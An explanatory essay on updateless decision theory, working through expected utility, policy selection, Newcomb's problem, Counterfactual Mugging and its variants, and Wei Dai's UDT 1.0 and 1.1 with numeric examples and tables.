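# Updateless Decision Theory and the Choice of Which Information to Ignore

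## What does it mean to update, and to choose a policy?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (anything that makes choices, usually a person) should choose, given what it believes and wants. Updateless decision theory, or UDT, is a family of proposals in this field. Wei Dai began it in 2009 with the online essay *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In most theories of rational choice, the agent learns what it can about its situation and then takes whichever act looks best given what it has learned. Under UDT, the agent finds the complete plan that was best according to the beliefs it held before it received the information. It then follows that plan, even when what it has since learned counts against doing so.

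Both procedures usually lead to the same act, but they can lead to different acts when someone else can anticipate what the agent would do. Explaining why requires a few standard tools.

### Expected utility and updating

An agent's utilities are numbers that measure how much it wants each possible outcome, and its probabilities measure how confident it is that each will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins $6 on heads and loses $4 on tails, and the agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally. The bet's expected utility is ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1. Refusing has an expected utility of 0, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the bet.

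Evidence changes an agent's probabilities. Suppose urn A holds three red balls and one black, and urn B holds one red and three black. A fair coin toss decides which urn is placed, unlabelled, in front of the agent, who may buy a ticket for $6 that pays $10 if the urn is A. The agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it holds before seeing any evidence, gives each urn ½. Under the prior, buying the ticket has an expected value of ½ × $10 − $6 = −$1, so the agent should not buy it.

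Now the agent draws a ball and it is red. The conditional probability of urn A given red is the probability of "A and red" divided by the probability of red:

P(A | red) = P(A and red) / P(red) = (½ × ¾) / ½ = ¾

When the probability of A rises from ½ to ¾, the expected value of buying the ticket is ¾ × 10 − 6 = +1.50, so the agent should buy it. If the ball had been black, the probability of A would have fallen to ¼ and the expected value to −3.50.

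To update is to replace the prior with probabilities conditional on what one has learned, and to decide using those. Philosophers call this replacement rule conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* attaches two conditions to it: the evidence must be everything new that the agent has learned, and its prior probability must have been above zero. The agent assigns probability 0 to every possibility that the evidence excludes and scales up the rest until they sum to 1. Nothing that happens in the excluded possibilities can then affect the decision. For example, an agent holding a red ball ignores what would have happened if the ball had been black.

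### Policies

The agent could also have decided before the draw to buy on red and decline on black. A rule like this, which gives an action for every observation the agent might make, is a policy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) treats a policy as a mapping from observations to actions. In a small problem, this mapping fits in a table with a row for each observation. With two possible actions, two possible observations allow 2 × 2 = 4 policies, and ten allow 1,024. Policy selection means choosing the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, then taking the action it prescribes for whatever the agent observes.

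We can compare the two methods on an ordinary problem. A forecaster announces either "rain" or "dry". In a hundred typical days, she announces rain on 40, and it rains on 30 of those. She announces dry on the other 60, and it rains on 6 of those. Carrying an umbrella is a nuisance that lowers the agent's utility by 2 units in any weather. Going without one lowers it by 10 units if it rains and has no effect if it stays dry.

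Take updating first. After "rain" the probability of rain is 30/40, or 0.75, so leaving the umbrella at home has an expected cost of 7.5 against 2 for taking it. The agent takes it. After "dry" the probability is 0.1, leaving it costs 1 in expectation, and the agent leaves it. A planner who works from the prior, before hearing any forecast, compares all four policies:

| After "rain" | After "dry" | Expected utility under the prior |
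|---|---|---|
| take | take | −2.0 |
| take | leave | −1.4 |
| leave | take | −4.2 |
| leave | leave | −3.6 |

The best policy is to take the umbrella after "rain" and leave it after "dry", which is just what the updating agent does. The structure of the sum explains the match:

EU(policy) = 0.4 × (value of the act after "rain") + 0.6 × (value of the act after "dry")

Each observation opens a branch, a way the day might go, and each branch contributes one term. What the agent does after one forecast affects only that branch's term, so the planner can maximise the whole sum by maximising each term separately. The updating agent does the same calculation after hearing the forecast, but without the weight of 0.4 or 0.6. That weight scales both options equally, so it doesn't change which is better. Planning and updating therefore agree whenever two conditions hold: the payoff in each branch depends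 only on what the agent does in that branch, and the agent's policy doesn't affect how likely the branches are.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that selects policies can always copy an updating agent, whose conduct is one of the policies in the table, but an updating agent cannot always copy the best policy. Policy selection therefore never does worse when measured by the prior. This holds by construction, but it doesn't settle whether the prior is the right measure for an agent that now knows more.

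### When one branch depends on another

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game, played once, in which the sum no longer splits into separate terms. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob or hide it. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is High. Alice loses *p*² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants *p* to be small. Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − *p*)² if it is High, so he does best by stating his true belief. He cannot see Alice's face, but he reasons well about what sort of player she is.

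Alice looks at her card and it is Low. If she updates, the case is easy: show it, Bob says 0, and she loses nothing, the best result the game allows. The trouble lies with the High card she might have held. If Alice is a player who shows Low cards, a hidden card tells Bob that it must be High, and hiding it would have done her no good. All four of her policies, assuming that Bob has worked out which one she follows, come to this:

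| With High | With Low | Loss if High | Loss if Low | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| show | show | $1 | $0 | 50¢ |
| hide | show | $1 | $0 | 50¢ |
| show | hide | $1 | $0 | 50¢ |
| hide | hide | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

Before the deal, Alice would want to be someone who always hides her card. Once she holds the Low card, that policy costs her 25 cents she could have kept by showing it, while the protection it gives her is in a branch she now knows she is not in.

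Alice's problem here comes entirely from Bob's skill. If a dull opponent took his place and said ½ whenever he saw no card, whatever Alice's habits were, hiding a High card would cost her 25 cents and showing a Low one would cost nothing. Her expected loss would be 12.5 cents, the lowest of the four policies, and she would choose the same policy by updating on each card as it came. The cards, the stakes and the information that reaches Alice are unchanged, but her loss with a High card no longer depends on what she would have done with a Low one.

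Demski and Garrabrant consider this game equivalent to Counterfactual Mugging, in which a predictor asks the agent for money after a coin lands the wrong way.

### Omega, and two theories of choice

Most of the literature replaces Bob with Omega, an imagined predictor who is honest and highly reliable. Omega knows what an agent would do in a given situation and acts accordingly. Omega is best known from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Omega has already predicted the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the prediction was one-boxing.

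The two leading theories of rational choice disagree about this problem. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news. In causal decision theory (CDT), it chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates the evidential values for an agent who is 95 per cent confident in the prediction. One-boxing is worth 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000. The evidential agent therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor who is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. The causal agent's choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box. Whatever probability *q* it gives to the million being there, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both.

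Two-boxers sometimes argue from an imaginary friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. She will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent hardly needs to wait for her advice. One-boxers reply that people who reason this way get a thousand dollars, while those who don't get a million. Two-boxers think this proves little, because business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but upgrading doesn't make anyone rich. They say Omega gave the one-boxers better options, and the one-boxers then passed up $1,000. Both camps accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether a correlation that the act does not cause should count in its favour. The textbook reports no consensus after more than fifty years.

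Newcomb's problem in this form is not yet about updating. The agent observes nothing that depends on the prediction before it chooses, so a policy is a table with a single row and choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. Making both boxes transparent changes that. In the version that MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time fills the second box if and only if the prediction was that the agent would take that box alone *on seeing it full*. They write the quantity that each theory has the agent maximise as follows, where *d* is the act and *o* the observation:

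EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs = o]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = o]

The "do" means that the act is treated as if it were set from outside, cut off from whatever would normally have led to it, so it gives no evidence about its causes. This is the only difference between the two lines, since both condition on the observation. An agent that sees the million already knows it is there, so its act can give no further evidence about it, and the evidential agent takes both boxes, as the causal agent does.

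Agents of this kind rarely see the million dollars, because the predictor foresees what they would do with a full box and leaves it empty 99 times in 100. MacDermott and colleagues put their expected winnings at $11,000. In the earlier example, Alice's habits with a Low card changed how much she lost with a High one. Here the payoffs for each box stay fixed, but what the agent would do with a full box changes how likely it is to face an empty one. Either agent would accept a precommitment, a step that binds or penalises its own later choice, if someone offered one in time. In this case, a binding promise to take only the one box on seeing it full would raise expected winnings to $990,010.

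An agent that would pay to restrict its own later choices in this way lacks dynamic consistency, the property of later doing what one earlier wanted oneself to do. The entry on updateless decision theory at LessWrong, a discussion forum, gives the everyday example of a person who plans in the evening to get up early but hits the snooze button in the morning. That person comes to value sleep more, relative to an early start, as the alarm approaches, whereas the agent in the transparent-box problem values money the same way throughout and only its information changes.

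How early the agent would need to commit depends on the theory. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem based its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent would favour two-boxing at any time after birth, since no commitment it made then could affect the prediction. Under UDT the date of the prediction does not matter, because the agent does what it would have wanted to commit to, whether or not it ever had the opportunity.

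CDT and EDT are about the best act for an agent in a given situation, while UDT is about the best policy. The essay *Coherent Care* argues that this difference does not remove the disagreement between them. It proposes treating a decision procedure as a design, putting it into the whole problem, including branches it may never encounter, and recording how it does on average. The one-boxing design wins by that test. But the argument will persuade only those who accept average winnings as the test, and the two-boxer rejected that test in the remark about business class.

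An agent that chooses its policy by the prior can still act on what it learns. The best umbrella policy prescribes different actions after "rain" and after "dry", so the agent acts on the forecast. Alice's best policy against Bob is to hide the card whether it is High or Low, so her action doesn't depend on which card she holds. Both agents have learned something true and relevant to their payoffs, but only the agent with the umbrella should let it guide the choice of action. This raises the question of which of the things an agent learns its choice should depend on.

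## Should you pay Omega once the coin has landed?

When Alice hides a Low card from Bob, she gives up 25 cents to protect herself in a deal where she held a High one. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) had already posed this kind of choice with larger sums. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and so it is asking you for $100. Paying would change nothing else in the world. Omega adds that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay on tails. You know that Omega is honest and predicts you correctly.

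Nesov first looks at the deal from before the toss, when heads and tails each have a probability of ½:

EU(pay) = ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

EU(refuse) = ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

By that measure you should pay. But the coin has landed tails, you will never see the $10,000, and paying leaves you $100 poorer.

Tails corresponds to Alice's Low card. Giving up 25 cents when the card is Low saves her 75 cents when it is High, a return of three to one, compared with a hundred to one in Nesov's bargain. Both problems require imagining what the world would be like if one had observed something different, which Demski and Garrabrant call an "observation counterfactual."

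Nesov added conditions that rule out the easier reasons for paying. You knew nothing about the game until Omega told you the result, so you could not precommit. With some warning, you could have signed a contract under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse to pay Omega. On tails you would then pay $100 to avoid losing $1,000, and you would not need an unusual theory of choice to justify it. Omega will also never come back, so paying cannot earn you a better deal next time.

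The last condition is about physics. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some world, so a quantum coin would land heads somewhere and a copy of you would really collect the prize. Nesov makes the coin deterministic. It lands tails in nearly all such worlds, and you don't care about the few exceptions. (Replacing the coin with an unknown mathematical fact raises difficulties of its own.)

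The idea is at least 21 months older than Nesov's post. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* lists a blog post of 30 May 2007 in which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described his conversations with Joshua Von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley. In Von Korff's story, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. He can give the beggar a penny. The god gives him a gold coin, but only if he would have given a penny to a beggar that day. Von Korff's rule was to plan all future decisions so as to maximise expected utility now, and then stick to the plan, which means giving the penny. He added that if people could get food only in this way, the generous would thrive and generosity would spread. His traveller has a new encounter every day, though, so generosity repays him over the years, whereas Nesov's version offers no later repayment.

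### Why causal and evidential agents both refuse

Causal and evidential agents disagree about Newcomb's problem, but here they agree. Both update on the coin, so both give heads a probability of 0 before they compare the acts:

CDT: E[U | do(pay), tails] = −$100 and E[U | do(refuse), tails] = $0

EDT: E[U | pay, tails] = −$100 and E[U | refuse, tails] = $0

For the causal agent, paying only causes the loss of $100. The evidential agent also treats its act as evidence about Omega's prediction. In Newcomb's problem this evidence is valuable because the prediction determined what is in the opaque box. Here, once the coin has landed tails, the prediction has no effect on the agent's payoff. By paying, the agent learns that it would have won $10,000 on heads, but it doesn't receive any of that money.

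Now suppose that both agents hear about the game before the toss and before Omega has made any prediction. Signing the $1,000 contract would cause Omega to predict payment, and would also be evidence that Omega will predict it. Either agent gains $4,950 in expectation by signing, and would pay any amount less than that for the chance to sign. After tails, the same agent, with the same wants but new information, would pay any amount less than $100 to get out of the contract.

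The date of the prediction matters only to the causal agent. If Omega had made its prediction before anyone offered the contract, that agent would decline, because it would reason that signing could not affect the prize and would only add a ½ chance of having to pay $100. An evidential agent would still sign, as long as it had not yet seen the coin.

An updateless agent pays without a contract. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai writes the problem as a short program that takes the result of the toss as input. (In his version Omega asks for the money on heads, but this report follows Nesov, where Omega asks on tails.) The agent starts with $100. On tails, the program subtracts $100 if the agent's decision procedure returns "give $100" for the input "tails". On heads, it adds $10,000 if Omega predicts that the procedure would return "give $100" on tails. The agent's answer to "tails"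 therefore affects the balance in both branches. With a perfect predictor, giving leaves the agent with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. Dai's agent never sets the probability of the heads branch to zero, so it still counts the $10,000 after the coin has landed.

### How good must the predictor be?

To find the balance on heads, Dai's agent has to examine Omega's prediction routine and work out how accurate it is. Suppose Omega is right with probability *a*, whether the agent is a payer or a refuser. A payer then collects the prize on heads with probability *a*, and a refuser collects it by mistake with probability 1 − *a*:

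EU(pay) = ½ × (−100) + ½ × *a* × 10,000

EU(refuse) = ½ × (1 − *a*) × 10,000

Paying is the better policy when the first exceeds the second. This simplifies to 10,000(2*a* − 1) > 100, or *a* > 0.505.

| Omega's accuracy | Payer expects | Refuser expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2,450 | $2,500 |
| 0.505 | $2,475 | $2,475 |
| 0.6 | $2,950 | $2,000 |
| 0.9 | $4,450 | $500 |
| 1 | $4,950 | $0 |

Omega needs to predict only slightly better than a coin toss for a policy of paying to be worthwhile. The threshold for its accuracy is ½ + price/(2 × prize). The same formula gives the evidential agent's threshold of 50.05 per cent in Newcomb's problem.

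For paying to be worthwhile, Omega must be more likely to predict payment from a payer than from a refuser, and the difference between the two probabilities must exceed the price divided by the prize, here 0.01. High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee such a difference. If nine people in ten would pay, an Omega that predicts "pays" for everybody is right 90 per cent of the time, but refusers get the same prize as payers, so paying wastes $100.

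The table makes no difference to an agent that updates. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, it loses $100 by paying, whether Omega predicts perfectly or guesses.

### The case for each answer

Someone who refuses to pay can accept all of Nesov's arithmetic. She admits that, as someone who refuses, she would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. But it landed tails, and nothing she does now can get her that money. She already agrees with payers that refusers do badly on heads, so repeating the point adds nothing.

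Nesov strengthens the refuser's case with a principle that one-boxers often use against two-boxers: a rational agent should care about winning, and should give up any habit of reasoning that makes it lose. On tails, this seems to favour keeping the money. Nesov writes that nothing stands between Omega and your $100 except your "ritual of cognition", and asks whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit can count as winning. The comparison with Newcomb's problem helps the refuser, because someone who one-boxes as if she had promised to usually finds a million dollars in the box, while someone who pays Omega as if she had promised to loses $100.

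Commenters on Nesov's post tested the payers with a more extreme case, in which Omega would have given you some enormous benefit if the coin had landed heads, and now asks you to murder fifteen people. One commenter replied that you would more likely have gone insane than met Omega. Another said this dodged the question, which is what you should do if you are sane. The exchange shows that agreeing to pay $100 is weak evidence that someone accepts the reasoning, since most people can afford to lose that much. It does not refute the payers, who may think that some acts are wrong whatever the policy behind them.

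The best-known argument for paying in that discussion starts from the case where the coin lands heads and Omega says, "I would have given you $10,000, but I worked out that you would have refused me $100 on tails." You would then wish you had been the kind of person who pays. Before the toss, this case is as likely as the one in which Omega asks for money, so you should want to be that kind of person, and being that kind of person means paying when the coin lands tails.

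Another commenter objected that the two scenes are no longer equally likely, because Omega has already tossed the coin. This seems right. The reversal shows which disposition you would have wanted beforehand, which the refuser never disputed. Both sides agree that an agent warned in advance should commit to paying. They disagree about whether an agent that had no warning has a reason to pay now because it would have planned to if warned. This is part of a wider dispute about whether it is rational to follow plans.

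Another argument in the same discussion uses an everyday case. A company is selling tickets at $100 each for a prize of $10,000, and only two are left, one of which must win. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks you for his $100. Most people would pay him, even though the ticket is now worthless, because it was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob is a friend, and you would like him to do the same again. He also didn't make your share of a win depend on your willingness to cover a loss. Without the friendship and the prospect of future favours, it is much less clear that most people would pay.

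The same problem affects a suggestion many readers find persuasive, to imagine a world where Omega is well known and has a long record of keeping such promises. Paying feels more natural there, but that world violates Nesov's conditions in two ways. People would expect to meet Omega and could prepare, and those who paid would be visibly richer than those who refused.

### A second predictor who rewards refusers

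A commenter on Nesov's post attacked the calculation itself by inventing No-mega, a predictor as honest and reliable as Omega. No-mega asks for nothing. It works out what you would have done if Omega had asked you for $100, and gives you $10,000 if you would have refused. Now imagine a box from which No-mega will emerge with probability *p*, and Omega with probability 1 − *p*. You must choose your policy before it opens:

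EU(pay) = (1 − *p*) × 4,950

EU(refuse) = *p* × 10,000

Paying is better when *p* is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. Another commenter, using a prize of 10 and a price of 1, got 9/29, or about 0.31. Raising both prizes together hardly helps the payer. The threshold never rises above one third, because a payer wins on only one face of Omega's coin, while a refuser wins whenever No-mega appears.

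In November 2020, a writer on LessWrong turned this into an argument that UDT itself recommends refusing. Before you have met either predictor, you have no obvious reason to think Omega more likely than No-mega. If you give each of them ½, the prior looks like this:

| Possibility | Probability | Payer gets | Refuser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | ¼ | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | ¼ | −$100 | $0 |
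| No-mega | ½ | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

When Omega is standing in front of you, you know equally well that the No-mega row and the heads row are false. You should refuse to pay if you cross out both rows or keep both. You should pay only if you cross out No-mega and keep heads, so on this argument, anyone who pays needs to justify treating the two rows differently.

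One answer is that the prior should not treat Omega and No-mega as equally likely. A reply in the discussion *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* argues that people usually specify the prior as part of the thought experiment, and that an agent with a broad, realistic prior would pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. Simplicity offers some support for this, since a description of No-mega has to include a description of Omega's game and is therefore longer. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for each additional binary digit needed to state it, ten more digits would make No-mega about a thousand times less probable than Omega. But this relies on a particular prior, and the 2020 writer had an intuition that Omega was more probable but saw no rigorous way to defend it.

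Others replied that the objection proves too much. Anyone can invent a predictor who pays $50,000 to people who would pay Omega, or who punishes one-boxers, and so get any answer to any problem of this type. If all such predictors are allowed, their effects may roughly cancel, and the answer then depends on Omega's offer. If an updateless agent knows that a particular No-mega exists, it should take that into account and may well refuse to pay. On this view, Nesov's problem stipulates that no such predictor exists, just as Newcomb's problem stipulates that nobody will steal the boxes.

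That defence preserves the $4,950 figure, but Nesov's calculation assumes that you know about Omega's offer and don't yet know how the coin landed. Nobody in his story is ever in that state, because you learn about both in the same conversation. To reach it, you have to ignore the result of the coin toss while still taking the offer into account. This makes the problem solvable, and most discussions of Counterfactual Mugging do it without comment. An agent that ignored nothing would refuse to pay, while one that ignored everything it knew would have to form a view about every predictor it could conceive of.

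### When Omega asks on either face

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a symmetric version of the problem, removes the feature that people who refuse to pay rely on. Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called Cousin_it independently came up with it. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result, and asks for $100 whichever way it landed. Omega then gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

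| On heads | On tails | Result if heads | Result if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| pay | refuse | −$100 | $10,000 |
| refuse | pay | $10,000 | −$100 |
| refuse | refuse | $0 | $0 |

The name comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Here the two players are you on heads and you on tails. Refusing saves $100 whatever you would have done on the other face, so a causal agent refuses on both faces and ends with nothing, whereas an agent who pays on both ends with $9,900 whichever way the coin lands.

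In the original problem, someone who refuses to pay can say that the payer's gains were in a branch that never happened. She can't say this in the symmetric version, because the payer is $9,900 richer in the branch that did happen. So what you would have done in situations you know you are not in can matter to you, because Omega can make your actual winnings depend on it.

It does not follow that you should pay in Nesov's original problem. Suppose an evidential agent has fully updated on seeing heads, and regards its choice on heads as good evidence of what it would have done on tails. Paying is then evidence that it will receive the $10,000, so it pays whenever doing so raises by more than 0.01 the probability that it would have paid on tails. Like a one-boxer, it is reasoning about money it may actually receive, not sacrificing anything for a branch it knows to be unreal. In Nesov's problem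 no money is coming on tails, however strong the evidence, so the agent can consistently pay in one case and refuse in the other.

One could try to break the link between the two choices by charging $200 on tails and $100 on heads. But someone who would pay $100 for a prize of $10,000 would very probably pay $200 as well, and much of the evidence would therefore remain.

A commenter on *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition* proposed a simpler variant, a prisoner's dilemma against the version of you that saw the coin land the other way, and concluded that you shouldn't defect against counterfactual versions of yourself just because they aren't real. This reasoning fits symmetric games, where the other version's choice affects your payoff. In the original problem, the version of you that sees heads makes no choice and can do nothing for you.

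In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, one of the game's two inventors admits that the first version helped less than he had hoped in explaining the original mugging. His new version lowers the price to $1 and replaces the prize with a threat. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would have done if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope before explaining the game and asking for the dollar. After you decide, Omega opens the envelope and does you $1 million of damage if it predicted that you would have refused.

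One reader answered that he would keep his dollar, since his counterfactual self didn't exist and could not be punished. Others pointed out that by saying so he had told Omega what he would do however the coin landed, so the envelope would contain a refusal and the damage would be real. Another sceptic asked why this should persuade a defender of CDT who already accepts losing to Omega in other problems. It probably wouldn't, since she can say, as two-boxers do, that she couldn't control what was in the envelope and that paying would only have cost her another dollar.

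A side bet brings the original problem closer to the symmetric one. Suppose you are a payer and can bet on Omega's coin at even odds before the toss. You stake $5,050 on tails. If the coin lands heads, you lose the bet and receive the prize, for a total of $4,950. If it lands tails, you win the bet and pay Omega $100, for the same total. Whatever bet a refuser makes, a payer can choose one that leaves her $4,950 better off than the refuser however the coin lands. But to place the bet she must know about the game before the toss, and anyone who knew that much could have signed Nesov's contract instead.

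## Is ignoring the coin the same as choosing a policy?

Following UDT is different from ignoring the coin, but Counterfactual Mugging is too simple a problem to show why. In that problem, three kinds of agent pay Omega $100 on tails and would collect $10,000 on heads: one who signed Nesov's contract in time, one who follows UDT, and one who has resolved to act as if she didn't know how the coin landed.

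The contract changes the payoffs, so an agent that has signed it can update on tails, pick the best act and still pay. The resolution changes the agent's beliefs instead of the payoffs. The agent resets the probability of heads to ½ and picks the act that does best on that assumption. An agent that selects a policy also starts from ½, but it chooses an act for each face of the coin, then looks at the coin to see which one to carry out.

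### A coin worth looking at

The difference appears once the agent has a reason to look at the coin. Suppose Omega holds it up and offers $50 for correctly naming the face showing. The original bargain over the $100 still applies, and Omega predicts perfectly.

A policy now has to cover what to say on heads, what to say on tails, and whether to pay on tails. There are eight such policies, and the expected value of each is

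EU = 25*h* + 25*t* + 4,950*p*

Here *h* is 1 if the agent names heads correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *t* is defined the same way for tails, and *p* is 1 if the agent pays and 0 if it refuses.

| Agent | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on the coin | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Ignores the coin, always says "heads", pays | $10,050 | −$100 | $4,975 |
| Selects a policy by the prior | $10,050 | −$50 | $5,000 |

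The updating agent names the face correctly whether the coin lands heads or tails, but it refuses to pay. The agent that ignores the coin pays but has to guess the face, and it would average $4,975 whether it always said "heads", always said "tails" or guessed at random. It must also ignore Omega's request for money, because Omega asks only on tails and the request would reveal the result. The policy selector pays and names the face it sees.

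The last two rows differ by only $25 because the prize for naming the face is small. With a prize of *N* dollars, the updating agent expects *N*, the agent that ignores the coin expects 4,950 + *N*/2, and the policy selector expects 4,950 + *N*. Ignoring the coin is therefore worse than updating when *N* is above 9,900, while selecting a policy is better than updating by $4,950 for any *N*.

An updating agent that had signed the contract would also expect $5,000, minus the price of the contract, because it can still name the face it sees. Such a commitment can be narrow. When a commenter worried about predictors with the opposite incentives, Nesov replied that you precommit to giving $100 only in the exact situation he described, not to anyone who asks.

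The coin should guide what the agent says but not whether it pays. What the agent says about either face affects its winnings only on that face, so updating is as harmless there as it was with the umbrella, whereas payment on tails also determines what the agent receives on heads. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, draws such problems as trees in which the agent moves at some points, chance at others, and a "telepathic robot" at the rest. The robot's move depends on the agent's strategy, whether or not the agent has carried it out yet. If a tree contains no robots and the agent never forgets anything, the agent can find its best strategy by updating and working backwards from the end. If the tree does contain robots, AlephNeil advises maximising expected utility without conditioning on where in the tree one is.

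### Does an updateless agent always do the same thing?

According to a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging*, updateless decision theory allows different actions in different circumstances, because you do what your past self would have committed you to doing in the situation you are in. The commenter was replying to someone who thought the theory required setting a policy now and never revising it, even on learning which predictor had turned up. That is roughly how the word "updateless" sounds, since it suggests an agent that picks one act and performs it whatever happens.

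LessWrong's entry on UDT gives the example of a woman who threatens to hunt a man down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose that a theft costs her $100, that retaliating costs her another $300, and that he always steals from people who let it go but only one time in twenty from people who retaliate. Retaliating then costs her 0.05 × $400 = $20 on average, and letting it go costs her $100. Once he has stolen, retaliating only adds to her loss, so it is irrational in standard game theory, but UDT still recommends it. This policy depends entirely on what she observes. If she ignored whether he had stolen, she would have to beat him up in both cases or in neither, and he would have no reason to hold back.

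Often the best policy is to do exactly what an updating agent would do. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai describes an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent watches the balls come out one by one, and before each draw it states a probability that the next ball will be red. It scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so a confident mistake lowers its score heavily. The best policy by the prior is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In Dai's sample run the agent begins at 0.5, drops to 0.44 after one red ball and to 0.375 after two, and finishes with a total of −7.98. Any other order of draws would give the same total. An agent that ignored the draws would do best to say 0.5 every time, for a total of −10.

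An updateless agent uses its observations, but only as part of the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior. Dai's agent states the same numbers a Bayesian would because that policy has the highest expected score.

### From UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1

Dai's first version of the theory, now UDT 1.0, does not choose a whole policy. It treats the agent as a program, S, which receives an input X containing everything the agent remembers and perceives, and returns an output Y. The ways the world might be are also programs, and some of them run S at some point. The agent has preferences about their execution histories, meaning the full record of what happens when each one runs. In the notation of McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent calculates for every possible output Y

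EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

and returns the Y for which this is highest. The sum runs over every combination E of execution histories, and U(E) is the utility of that combination. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E is what happens if S returns Y on receiving X. Dai calls the source of these probabilities the agent's "mathematical intuition", a placeholder for a method that nobody had yet worked out.

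In this formula, UDT 1.0 uses the observation X only to identify which question the agent is answering. A Bayesian would instead treat X as evidence and rule out every world in which the agent does not observe it. Dai allows the agent to leave a world out of the calculation only if that world never runs S on X and nothing in it depends on what S would return. Such a world contributes the same amount whatever the agent chooses. The agent can't leave out the heads branch of Counterfactual Mugging, because Omega's prediction there depends on the agent's answer to "tails".

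UDT 1.0 is therefore quite different from ignoring the coin. In the game with the $50 prize, it would also collect $5,000 on average, provided the agent assumes that its answer on one face has no bearing on its answer on the other.

In February 2010 Dai published a counterexample to his own algorithm in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*. In it, Omega tells you that it has just copied you and given each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Yours is 1. You must choose A or B without talking to the other copy. Each of you gets $10 if your choices differ and nothing otherwise.

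To apply UDT 1.0, you ask what your answering A on input 1 implies about the other copy's answer on input 2. If it implies that the other copy also answers A, then by symmetry your answering B implies that the other answers B, and you get nothing either way. If it implies that the other copy answers B, then by symmetry your answering B implies that the other answers A. Both options then look worth $10, so you might as well say A. But the other copy runs the same program, so on seeing a 2 it finds the same tie and also says A, and neither of you gets anything.

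In the repaired version, UDT 1.1, the agent puts its input aside at first. It calculates the value of every map *f* from inputs to outputs that it might be following:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) · U(E)

It finds the map with the highest value, and only then looks up what that map prescribes for X. Dai's problem has four maps:

| On seeing 1 | On seeing 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
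| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two maps still tie for best, but the tie no longer does any harm. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way and choose the same map, say the one in the third row. The copy that sees 1 then answers A, and the copy that sees 2 answers B. If they chose single answers instead, breaking ties the same way would make them both give the same answer, and they would fail.

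McAllister points out that finding the best map requires no input, so an agent that remembers the result never has to calculate an expected utility again. A comment under Dai's 2009 essay had already proposed something close to this. The agent would imagine that its creator had unlimited time to write a table of the best output for every possible input, then return the entry for the input it received, X. A reader nicknamed this "pass the buck" decision theory.

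Several readers of the 2010 post found the problem easy. A comes before B and 1 comes before 2, so copy 1 should say A and copy 2 should say B. The copies could also randomise, but if each tosses a coin, they will differ only half the time and expect $5 each. Dai replied that a person can of course find the answer, but he wanted to know whether an algorithm would find it just from the logical connections between its own outputs. UDT 1.0 doesn't guarantee that it would.

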